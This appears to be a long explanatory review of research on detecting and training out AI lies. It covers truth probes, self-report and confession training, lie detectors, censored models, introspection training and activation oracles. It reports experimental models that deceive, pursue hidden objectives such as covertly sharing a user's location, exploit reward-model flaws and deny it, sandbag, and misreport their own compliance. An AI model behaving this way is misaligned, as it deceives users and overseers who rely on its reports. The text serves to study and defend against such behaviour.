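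On Bob's hard questions, this probe picked out the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores, although its training data included no hard questions and none of Bob's errors. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

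On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one, just as a model could become an honest reporter or an evaluator simulator. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting his answers. They therefore chose the earliest layer that performed nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. The engineers could apply this rule using only claims they had already checked.

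Methods that don't need correct labels might seem better suited to hard questions, because researchers can train them on those questions directly. One such method searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. It recovered 54% of the difference when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. (Canavan and colleagues put methods of this kind through further stress tests in 2026.)

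This experiment bears more directly on honesty than the others described here, because it compares a model's answers with a signal of what the model represents as true. But the model may not be lying when it gives Bob's wrong answers. In several tasks, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* a statement is true, so a model that follows Bob's rule could be honestly reporting Bob's opinion. In other tasks, the model may have learned to give Bob's answers by reflex. The experiment shows that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers can still hold the right ones in its activations, and that a probe trained on easy questions can often find them.

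Suppose the engineers build such a probe for the assistant, and the probe reads "false" on the claim that a 300-page derivation has no gap. The assistant might be lying, but it might also have no view on the derivation, or the probe might have failed on a claim that depends on so many steps. The reading would justify sending the derivation to an expert, but not accusing the assistant of dishonesty.

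## Do honesty training and lie detectors work beyond the lies they were built on?

Training a model not to lie, or training a detector to catch its lies, requires examples of lies. People can label a lie with confidence only when they can check the claim, so researchers usually produce the lies themselves by instructing, pressuring or fine-tuning a model to say false things. The battery engineers would want to use honesty training or a lie detector for the 160 claims they can't check, where any lies would probably have some other cause. Either method helps the engineers only if it also works on kinds of lies that were not among the training examples.

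### From admitting errors to admitting goals

Self-report fine-tuning trains a model to say, when asked, whether its previous answer was false. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used it to test whether a model that learns to admit simple factual errors will also admit to a secret goal.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 conversations, two for each of 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether that was true, and the model says yes. In the other, the model answers wrongly and then says no. For example, it calls cell death from injury "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis", then admits that this was not the truth. The training included the wrong answers, so the model learned both to make errors and to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave false answers 39% of the time and was 96% accurate at saying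 whether an answer was true.

The researchers then tested the model on four tasks very different from its training. In each, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the conversation starts) set a hidden objective and told the model to keep it secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip for a user while secretly sharing her location with an outside email address. In another, it tutored a user while working a suspicious link into the lesson. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model, starting with a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective. They also ran each task without a hidden objective as a control.

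They scored the admissions with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of admissions that are correct, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Self-report fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's F1 score for admitting hidden objectives from 0, because the original model never admitted anything, to 0.98. For comparison, a model that admits 18 of 20 hidden objectives and also claims two that don't exist has 90% precision and recall, and an F1 of 0.9. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. When Li and colleagues then gave it an innocent cover story, it still revealed just as many true details in three of the four tasks.

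Fine-tuning on 770 short exchanges about school subjects carried over surprisingly far. But the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. Li and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for goals a model has learned in training, which it might be unable to put into words. The model was also just as likely to pursue the hidden objective after the fine-tuning.

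The result is harder to interpret because the model had to disobey its system prompt to confess, and the fine-tuning had made it less obedient in general. When the system prompt and the user's instructions conflicted, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the reduced obedience probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

Another of their experiments suggests that the method depends on what the model believes. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, which it presumably believed. When they trained it to call that answer false, as the answer key said, it mostly stopped admitting hidden objectives. When they trained it to call the wrong answer true and the right answer false, much of the effect came back. Even with a perfect answer key, a developer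 could therefore weaken the training by including questions where the model is sincerely mistaken.

### Errors the model would never make

Self-report fine-tuning has an obvious cost, since it teaches the model to give wrong answers half the time. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by having GPT-4.1 admit errors that it already made. They asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then fine-tuned one copy on wrong answers the model had actually given and another on wrong answers it never gave, using the same questions for both. (Li and colleagues called the original method "on-policy", because the model learns to produce the errors itself. The follow-up calls it "off-policy", because the untrained model would never produce them.)

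| | Trained on errors it never makes | Trained on its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions that the original model gets right | 48% | 11% |
| Confession score under strong pressure | 48 | 5 |
| Rejects a wrong answer that it would never give | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects a wrong answer of its own | 27% | 47% |

The two scores of 48 in the table measure different things. The confession score is the rate of confession after a wrong answer minus the rate after a right one, so a model that confesses after every answer scores 0. For this test, the researchers supplied the model's answer and told the model to defend that answer and conceal any mistake. The copy trained on its own errors scored 5, no better than the original model. On the hidden-objective tasks, the copy trained on errors it never makes did almost perfectly, and the copy trained on its own errors did much worse.

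Even the original model readily admitted that a wrong answer was wrong when it was under no pressure to conceal this. A developer who checked only that case would have seen no difference between the copies.

Chaurasia and colleagues report in their introduction that the original model gets essentially 0% of the factual questions wrong, but in their results they report 9%. They don't explain the difference. They had selected questions that the model answered correctly, so 0% may come from the run used for selection and 9% from a fresh run. If so, 9% is the fairer baseline, and training the model on its own errors made it only slightly less accurate.

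Tests supported neither of two explanations for the difference in transfer. The first was that a model believes its own errors, so admitting them gives it no practice in admitting lies. If so, training on errors the model gave only 13% of the time on average should have transferred better than training on errors it gave 65% of the time, but the results were nearly identical. The second was that a model trained on its own errors learns only to reject its own answers. But it also rejected 89% of the wrong answers it would never have given, as did the other copy.

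All these results come from one model, GPT-4.1, mostly with a single random seed, and the experiment on belief was small. The model is closed, so the researchers couldn't examine its internals for a better explanation.

If the pattern holds, the version that transfers well is too inaccurate to use as the assistant. The developer could still use a fine-tuned copy as an auditor to answer questions about the original assistant's work. Li and colleagues tried this with conversations produced by the original GPT-4.1. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well as before, but it revealed fewer details and no longer resisted the cover story across all tasks.

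### Confessions with a separate reward

A developer might avoid teaching errors by rewarding honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and nothing the model admits there can lower its reward for the main answer.

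In one example, the user asks for a chef's letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't easily count words, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its true length. It then confesses that it probably failed to meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it hid depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would be about one in 18 if the model broke them in 80% of responses, and more than one in five if it broke them in 20%.

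The reward model can't determine for certain whether the answer followed the instructions. It scores how well the confession supports its account with evidence, so a model could in principle learn to write whatever confession scores well. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak reward model. The model learned to exploit it in its main answers, which grew less accurate even as their scores rose. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they disclosed nearly all its violations.

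OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing an account that the judge will accept. The result is evidence against the fear that training with a fallible evaluator must teach a model to simulate the evaluator. However, the model could easily report the facts in this case, because its context contained both its instructions and its answer. A false confession about a 300-page derivation might be no harder to produce than a true one. OpenAI also says that when the model failed to confess, it was usually because it hadn't noticed its mistake, and rewarding honesty can't fix that directly. The company calls the work a proof of concept, done with little data and computation.

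### A second personality that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, separate the honest part of the model more completely. They train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. The model first answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and tell the model to review the answer for a particular kind of problem. The model writes this review as an "honest persona" and ends it with a pass or a fail. Since the adapter is off while the model answers, training the reviewer can't make the answers worse.

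Dietz and colleagues recognised that the reviewer could become a simulator too. If someone who saw only the answer could write the training reviews, the model could match them most easily by predicting what such a person would say. They therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the reviews, information that an outside reader wouldn't have. For each task, they ran the model with a neutral system prompt and with one that encouraged misbehaviour, such as telling it to avoid upsetting the user when reviewing an essay. They showed Claude both prompts and which one had produced each answer. The final dataset had 28,321 examples on 11 topics, including flattery, fabricated statistics and attempts to cheat a scoring system.

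The main test used a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One such flaw was a preference for answers that mentioned a country's population in brackets, even when irrelevant. Because the flaws are invented, an outsider reading an answer has no particular reason to suspect that the model is exploiting one.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
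|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model reading the same answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues compare 96% accuracy with a baseline of about 0%, but those figures measure different things. A reviewer that never flags anything still passes every clean answer, so the untrained model's average is 50%. The ordinary Llama model is a more informative baseline. It flagged almost half of the exploitative answers without knowing about the flaws, so some of the signs were evidently visible in the text. The written reviews are stronger evidence that the persona used hidden knowledge, because they often named the invented flaw behind the answer.

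A version of the persona trained without any topics related to cheating scored the same 96.0%, which is good evidence that the training carries over between kinds of misbehaviour. But the persona failed badly on fabricated statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case it would have nothing hidden to reveal. This gap is a problem for the battery engineers, because a made-up measurement is one of the things they would most like the assistant to admit.

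### Comparing methods without labels from the test

These studies each used their own models and tests, so their results don't show which method is best. Wang and colleagues ran many methods on the same five settings. Three of these were the password-locked mathematics model, the model with secret instructions in cipher, and a Claude version of the model that exploits invented flaws. In a fourth, Claude picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the user hints at a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password.

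The fifth came from MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers. In one scenario, the model plays a campaign worker who must tell a voter whether the candidate kept a promise. Wang and colleagues expected lies of this kind to be easy to detect, because the model would admit the truth in any other conversation. They included MASK mainly to check that their methods worked in simple cases.

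No method could use labels or other guidance from the test settings, because people could not supply them where honesty matters most, such as in questions about a model's own plans. The most successful training data came from about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception. In one example, the model acts as a car adviser with orders to play down safety problems, and it reassures a driver whose brakes are grinding. The driver then asks whether that advice was honest, and the model learns to reply that it wasn't. In other examples, the user asks the model directly about its instructions, and it learns to reveal them.

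This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asks for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code had clearly less effect, so the models weren't simply forgetting how to lie. The best combination made the models honest in around 80% of cases or more in three settings. Results were worst for the model with the trained-in hidden goal, where honesty training reached 36% and prompting alone 10%. This setting most resembles the uncheckable claims about the assistant's own motives, but Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well the model knows its goal, so they can't say what the best possible score would be.

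Lie detection was harder to improve. The researchers showed each model a transcript of its own statements and asked whether the transcript contained anything false. This simple method had an average AUROC of 0.82, even though training had taught three of the five models to lie. Honesty training and a suitable prompt raised the average to 0.88. More complicated methods, including truth probes, did worse.

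The simple method worked because the models hadn't learned to defend their lies in other conversations. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that consistent deception doesn't easily arise by default, but they didn't try hard to create a model that deceives consistently.

False alarms would also limit how the engineers could use such a detector. Most of the detectors flagged around 5% of answers to ordinary questions, though some of the flagged answers did contain errors. If 2 of the assistant's 200 claims were lies and a detector caught both, it might also flag about 10 honest ones. The list would still help the engineers decide what to investigate, at least among the claims they have some way to check.

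### Detectors trained on one lie and tested on another

A detector may need more examples and a wider variety of lies. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Some settings use MASK scenarios. In another, the system prompt threatens to delete a chess-playing model if its rating gets too high, and the model picks a bad move. In yet another, a star marks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, after earlier examples in which the star always marked the correct one. The model chooses the starred answer and justifies it with a scientific argument that never mentions the star.

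Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the models could do with a good prompt and no fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap.

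The detectors worked mainly on lies similar to those they were trained on. Training on cases where a model falsely denied being able to draw with text characters helped detect deliberate mistakes in chess, since both involve pretending to be incapable. Training on factual lies didn't help detect lies told while playing a role. The detectors had probably learned signs of lying specific to each setting rather than signs common to lying in general.

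Larger models sometimes did better without any special training. When asked directly, the largest Qwen3 model in the study identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This suggests that much of the evidence was in the transcript, where another reader could find it. The engineers can't count on that, because a false claim about a simulation that only the assistant saw might look exactly like a true one.

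A more recent study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), reports a much more optimistic result for that case. It used probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of the transcripts, the text itself reveals the lie. For example, a model gives a false answer, a user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes. The probes were also more flexible than the usual single direction, and some combined activations from several layers and many words.

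The researchers then took two models, each trained to have a different hidden goal, and had both deny the same goal, so that the denial was a lie for one model and honest for the other. With any written reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told which one contained the lie. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on the training distribution, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had tested probes in this setting earlier in 2026 and found them ineffective.

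Alternatively, the probe may have been partly detecting how familiar the goal was to the model, because a model trained on a goal may process any mention of it differently. The researchers' usual scoring method should reduce this problem. They ask the model whether it was truthful, supply "Yes" and then "No" as its reply, and subtract one probe score from the other. This removes any part of the score that doesn't depend on the reply.

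It's unclear why these probes generalized so much better than the detectors by Hopkins and colleagues. The two studies used different models, kinds of lie and amounts of data. Their methods also differed, since the probes read activations while Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer a question. Most of the transcripts by Hollinsworth and colleagues are artificial, and only 5.5% include the step-by-step reasoning that current models often write before they answer.

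### Lies about censored subjects

Researchers made most of the models in these experiments lie, and a method might succeed only because such lies are unusually simple. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies models that already gave false answers. They come from Chinese developers, who train them to avoid or distort certain political subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, which suggests that they have knowledge that they usually withhold.

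The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 on which one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models was least accurate. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To get the correct facts, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and had another model verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. The researchers counted how many of these the Qwen3 models stated and how many they contradicted.

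Two of the methods that most reliably made the models more truthful were fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects and showing a model 16 of its own truthful answers to other questions. This is encouraging for the engineers, because the developer could produce both kinds of example from checkable claims. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer.

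The censored model judged its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model judged them, and probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and used less computation. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training a model to say something false had not taught it to defend the falsehood when asked about it in another way.

Another effective method put the question in a document where a "censored Chinese AI" avoids it and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer. The model continued the document with many more correct facts. But it may have been writing what a character called "Unbiased AI" would say, so the method draws out the model's knowledge without proving which version the model believes.

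These lies come from real products, which makes them better test cases than lies a researcher built for one experiment. They still result from training on a known list of subjects. The engineers know in advance that a censored model may mislead them about Tiananmen Square, but they don't know which questions about batteries the assistant might answer with a lie.

### How researchers decide what counts as a lie

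Every score in these studies depends on labels, and a false statement counts as a lie only if the model believed something else. The researchers establish this in different ways:

| Study | Evidence that the model knew better | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Chaurasia and colleagues | The system prompt states the objective that the model denies | The model may be playing a part, as instructed |
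| OpenAI | The model could see the instruction that it broke | It may not have noticed that it broke it |
| Dietz and colleagues | Earlier training taught the model to exploit specific flaws | It may not know why it wrote a particular answer |
| Wang and colleagues | The model shows the knowledge elsewhere, for example when nobody pressures it | Its beliefs may change with the setting |
| Hopkins and colleagues | The answer contradicts the model's neutral answer, and a second model judges it a lie | The judge may be wrong |
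| Casademunt and colleagues | The model sometimes answers correctly on the subject | It may know the subject but not the particular fact |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | The conversation states the fact, or the model needed it to do well in training | The model may not have taken it in |

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled their examples automatically, for instance by checking whether an answer changed when the user expressed an opinion. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, and it changed about 25% of them. For one kind of flattery, it changed 46%. In many of those cases, the model had probably just given a different answer by chance. To choose a model for the review, the researchers compared several with a human annotator, mostly on ten examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten cases of flattery but on only seven of ten misleading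 explanations.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda object that correct labels would still not be enough. As Hopkins and colleagues summarise their argument, many apparent lies may be reflexes. A stick insect misleads observers about what it is without planning to, and a model that agrees with whatever the user says may be similar. Safety researchers worry most about strategic lies. For example, an assistant might conclude that the manufacturer would reject the electrolyte if it knew about a fire, and hide the fire for that reason. A detector could recognise every reflex in a test set and still miss a lie of this kind.

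One response is to choose a target that is easier to define because it doesn't require a plan to deceive, as Wang and colleagues do. Hopkins and colleagues make a similar point about their factual cases: if a model says one thing when asked neutrally and the opposite under pressure, and then insists on it, something has gone wrong whatever we call it. The engineers would probably agree, since a false claim about a fire is dangerous whether it was planned or reflexive. This narrower target makes the labels more reliable, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on reflexive false claims would catch a strategic lie.

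Hollinsworth and colleagues also restrict themselves to statements that the model believes to be false, which they say avoids many, but not all, of the problems Smith and colleagues raised. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly states it, the model states it once the researchers remove a specific pressure, or the model could not have done so well in training without learning it. They trained their probes mainly on lies identified by the first kind of evidence, but the probes also caught lies about hidden goals, which are identified by the third. This is the strongest evidence so far that detectors can recognise more than the lies in their training data.

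However, researchers chose even those hidden goals, so they could label the denials as false. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test strategic deception during actual use, and say that detectors that fail on their controlled cases would probably fail on harder ones too. Methods that ask a model about its own statements work on current models largely because those models tell the truth when the question is asked in a different form, which an assistant with a reason to protect its lie might not do.

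## Can a model's reports about itself be trusted where they cannot be checked?

A model can report a hidden objective in its instructions just by rereading them, but the assistant can't check its claim "The client's preference did not affect my recommendation" that way. It needs some way to describe what happens inside its network. Researchers have tried to teach models to do this by fine-tuning them on questions about themselves. They have also trained separate models to read another model's activations, so that people don't have to rely on the first model's own reports.

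*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes the fine-tuning approach for perhaps the hardest case, which is whether AI systems have experiences, desires or other states that would matter morally. Researchers usually study such states in people by asking them. In a survey of consciousness researchers that the paper cites, the four most popular ways of checking whether someone consciously perceived something all relied on that person's own report. Asking a language model currently reveals very little, because it was trained on many human statements such as "I am in pain" and its developer may have rewarded it for claiming or denying feelings.

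### From known answers to unknown ones

Perez and Long suggest training a model on many questions about itself that people can answer, then asking it about states that nobody can verify. Some training questions are about its abilities, such as whether it knows more about one topic than another or whether it wrote a given passage. Others are about its processing, such as which part of a prompt most influenced its answer, or whether it looked for wheels when it decided that a picture showed a car.

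Perez and Long hope the model will learn to answer from introspective evidence, meaning its own internal states. But it could also use what they call extrospective evidence, which comes from outside the model. For example, a model that had read a report on its predecessor's mathematics scores could predict its own scores without introspection. Perez and Long would therefore remove as many such documents as possible from the training text. They would also prevent the model from estimating its accuracy by first writing and grading a batch of answers.

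Their plan has the same shape as Christiano's French experiment:

| | Uncertainty | Task performance | Internal representations | What influenced an answer | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the experiment | Training | Training | Held-out test | Held-out test | Question of interest |
| Understands the concept | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Applies it correctly to itself | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

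The ticks show what researchers would see if the training worked. Suppose a model that had learned to report its uncertainty and its performance also correctly described what influenced its answers. It would then have applied introspection to a new kind of question, and Perez and Long think one could reasonably hope that it could apply "desire" to itself as well.

Nobody can check the model's answers about desire the way they can check its answers about French tone, so the held-out tests show only that introspection carries over between questions with known answers. There is also less reason to assume that the model has the relevant knowledge, since nobody knows whether language models have desires.

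### Safeguards and their limits

To find out how much introspection contributes, Perez and Long would train a control model whose training includes similar questions that don't require introspection. For example, the first model learns to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", and the control learns to answer the same question without "your". Researchers would then ask both models whether they feel pain. If the control said yes 10% of the time and the first model 30%, the ratio of 3 would suggest that introspection training had made the claim more likely.

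The ratio wouldn't show that the claim is true, because training might have taught the model to say yes to questions about itself. Asking leading questions in both directions, such as "You can't feel pain, right?", would catch some of this bias. Perez and Long would also reword questions and train several versions of the model with trivial differences, such as the order of the training examples. If the versions were equally capable but disagreed about whether they felt pain, their reports would deserve little weight.

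Another test is whether a model keeps to its report when shown evidence against it. Someone who has just stubbed a toe won't be persuaded by a paper arguing that people don't feel pain. Researchers could show the model invented studies about AI consciousness and see whether its reports change more easily than its other beliefs. But a model might also keep to a report because of its training. If a developer had trained it hard to deny having feelings, it would probably still deny them after reading the studies.

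If developers removed every human-written document about feelings and consciousness from the training data, the model might not understand questions about these topics, and it would be worse at talking to people. Perez and Long suggest labelling such documents instead, so that the model learns to separate them from other text and researchers can ask their questions under the label for other text. They would also discard any human ratings of the model's claims about its own feelings. They expect these measures to reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

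Introspection training might also create the states it is meant to detect. On some theories, consciousness involves a system representing its own internal states, which is roughly what the training teaches. A trained model's "yes" would then be weak evidence that the original model was conscious, although a "no" would still be informative, because the training could only have made consciousness more likely. A similar problem arises if a developer rewards a romantic chatbot both for telling the truth and for claiming to have preferences, because the chatbot can satisfy both demands only by having preferences.

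Perez and Long accept that no report from a model would persuade someone who thinks only living organisms can be conscious. They also worry that a capable system might claim to suffer in order to advance its goals. They aren't confident that their approach will work, and much of its value depends on whether a model that can introspect on some questions can also do so on quite different ones. Experiments can test this.

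### Answer keys from interpretability

Such experiments need correct answers to questions about a model's processing. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can supply some of them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used three interpretability methods to produce answers, then fine-tuned models to give the same answers in words.

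In the first task, an explaining model describes a feature, which is a direction in a model's activations that responds to a particular kind of input. If a direction responds strongly to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The researchers insert the direction into the explaining model's input where a word would normally go, and the model writes a description. To score the description, they have a third model use it to predict how strongly the feature responds to each word in sample texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual responses.

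In the second task, the researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model has to predict whether the next word changes and, if so, what it becomes. The third task uses multiple-choice questions that end with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explaining model predicts whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

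The researchers tested the explaining models on new examples of each task. To see whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves, they also trained some to explain a different model. These results are for versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Llama explains Llama | Qwen explains Llama | Qwen explains Qwen | Llama explains Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.41 | | |
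| Whole activations (correlation) | 0.50 | 0.21 | | |
| Swapped activations (fully correct) | 48.6% | 41.7% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Removed hints (fully correct) | 18.2% | 33.1% | 62.7% | 14.6% |

Training made a large difference on some tasks. Before training, both models got 5% or less of the swapped-activation questions fully right. Untrained Qwen reported in only 0.4% of cases that a hint had changed its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

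Llama described its own features better than Qwen did, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size, which scored 0.40. Much of this advantage may come from a shared internal format rather than self-knowledge. An earlier Llama model of the same size described the features about as well. The larger model's score also rose to 0.45 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format, though it still did worse than the smaller model on whole activations. If this holds more generally, the battery engineers could get an equally good account of the assistant's features from a closely related model.

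The swapped-activation results support the same conclusion. When the researchers hid the swapped activation from Qwen, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so it could apparently work out most of the answers from the text and its own tendencies.

A capable model can evidently explain a weak model better than the weak model explains itself, as Qwen did with Llama on the hint task. Training lowered Llama's score slightly, from 21.0%, because the untrained model had done fairly well by mostly repeating the hint. Li and colleagues still see some evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, since each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

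The answer keys also contain errors. Llama's descriptions of its own features scored slightly higher than the reference descriptions used as the answer key. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that a judge model had marked as completely wrong and attributed only 27% of the errors to the explaining model. Most of the rest came from faulty reference descriptions, inconsistent marking or features that rarely respond to anything.

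Li and colleagues trained a separate explaining model for each task, so these scores mainly show that an ability carries over to new examples of the same task. For Perez and Long's argument to hold, training on features and hints would also have to improve answers to a different kind of question.

### Reports that keep up with a changing model

In those experiments, the explaining model described a frozen copy of the original. Training an assistant to explain itself may change how it behaves, so its explanations could accurately describe its behavior before the training but not after.

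Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens. They recorded how a Qwen model answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint, and wrote explanations of what removing the cue would do. They then fine-tuned the model on those explanations while penalising changes in its answers:

$$\text{training loss}=\text{error in explanations}+\lambda\times\text{change in answers}$$

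Fine-tuning still changed some of the model's answers. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, while the fine-tuned model answers B both times. Removing the hint no longer changes the answer, so the training explanation that it does is now wrong. In cases like this, the fine-tuned model described its current behaviour 79% of the time, although it had trained only on explanations of its old behaviour.

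The figure was 82% for a second task, in which the model judged who was in the wrong in stories from Reddit and the cue was whether the story was told in the first or third person. It was 63% for a third task, which asked whether the model would refuse a request if the user had a different role, such as kindergarten teacher or fiction writer. Refusals may be harder to predict because they are a property of a whole response, while the other tasks need only a short answer.

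Without the penalty, the models' answers changed more, and their explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. With it, the explanations seem to have drawn on the same computation as the answers. When Guo and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of questions, the swaps that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it.

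Guo and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the training examples have to stay close to what the model currently does. Most of their experiments support this, but one that varied the speed of learning did not, so other factors probably matter too. When they gave the model other training that changed its behaviour, its explanations changed to match without new examples. This is encouraging for a developer who updates the assistant often. They don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking or can report everything it computes.

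Their method also makes part of the assistant's claim checkable. The engineers could delete the client's stated preference from the prompt and run the assistant several more times to see whether its recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the claim is right in the sense that probably matters most to them. But this tests only the influences someone thinks to remove. The assistant might have inferred the preference from the tone of the client's emails, or tailored its recommendation to another reader's preferences.

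### Asking a second model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained each oracle from a copy of the model it would read. A prompt to the oracle might contain activations from an assistant's conversation with a client, followed by "What is the assistant's goal?" Because the oracle answers the question, the approach doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty.

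The training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle received activations from a conversation in which the model had special instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and had to answer questions about those instructions. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In most, it received the activations from a short stretch of text and had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) immediately before or after it. Researchers can produce as many examples of this last kind as they need because the text contains the answer.

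Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. They used the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, including 20 that give clues to a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. For models with secret instructions in code, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three sets of models, however, the oracle did no better than having the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's voice, a simple method that doesn't use activations.

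An oracle can also answer correctly without reading anything like a thought. Activations contain a lot of information about the text a model has just read, so the oracle might recover that text and answer from it as any reader would. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people. They took activations from the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, and the oracle had never learned anything about her, so it had to get the answer from the activations or guess.

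Oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made little difference to that score. The models themselves answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly. These results are good evidence that the oracles found some information beyond the text, but they missed most of the information the models had. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty.

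Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later found similar problems in oracles they trained at Anthropic, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, which used a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used only one narrow dataset of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

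They also point out that the oracle can use details in the question to make up an answer. If the engineers ask "Is the assistant hiding a fire?", the oracle can produce a plausible yes from the question alone. A description that mentions a fire when the engineers haven't asked about one would be stronger evidence.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a method that does not involve asking the model questions. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from this description alone. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

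The idea is that a description from which another model can recover the activation must contain much of the activation's information. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

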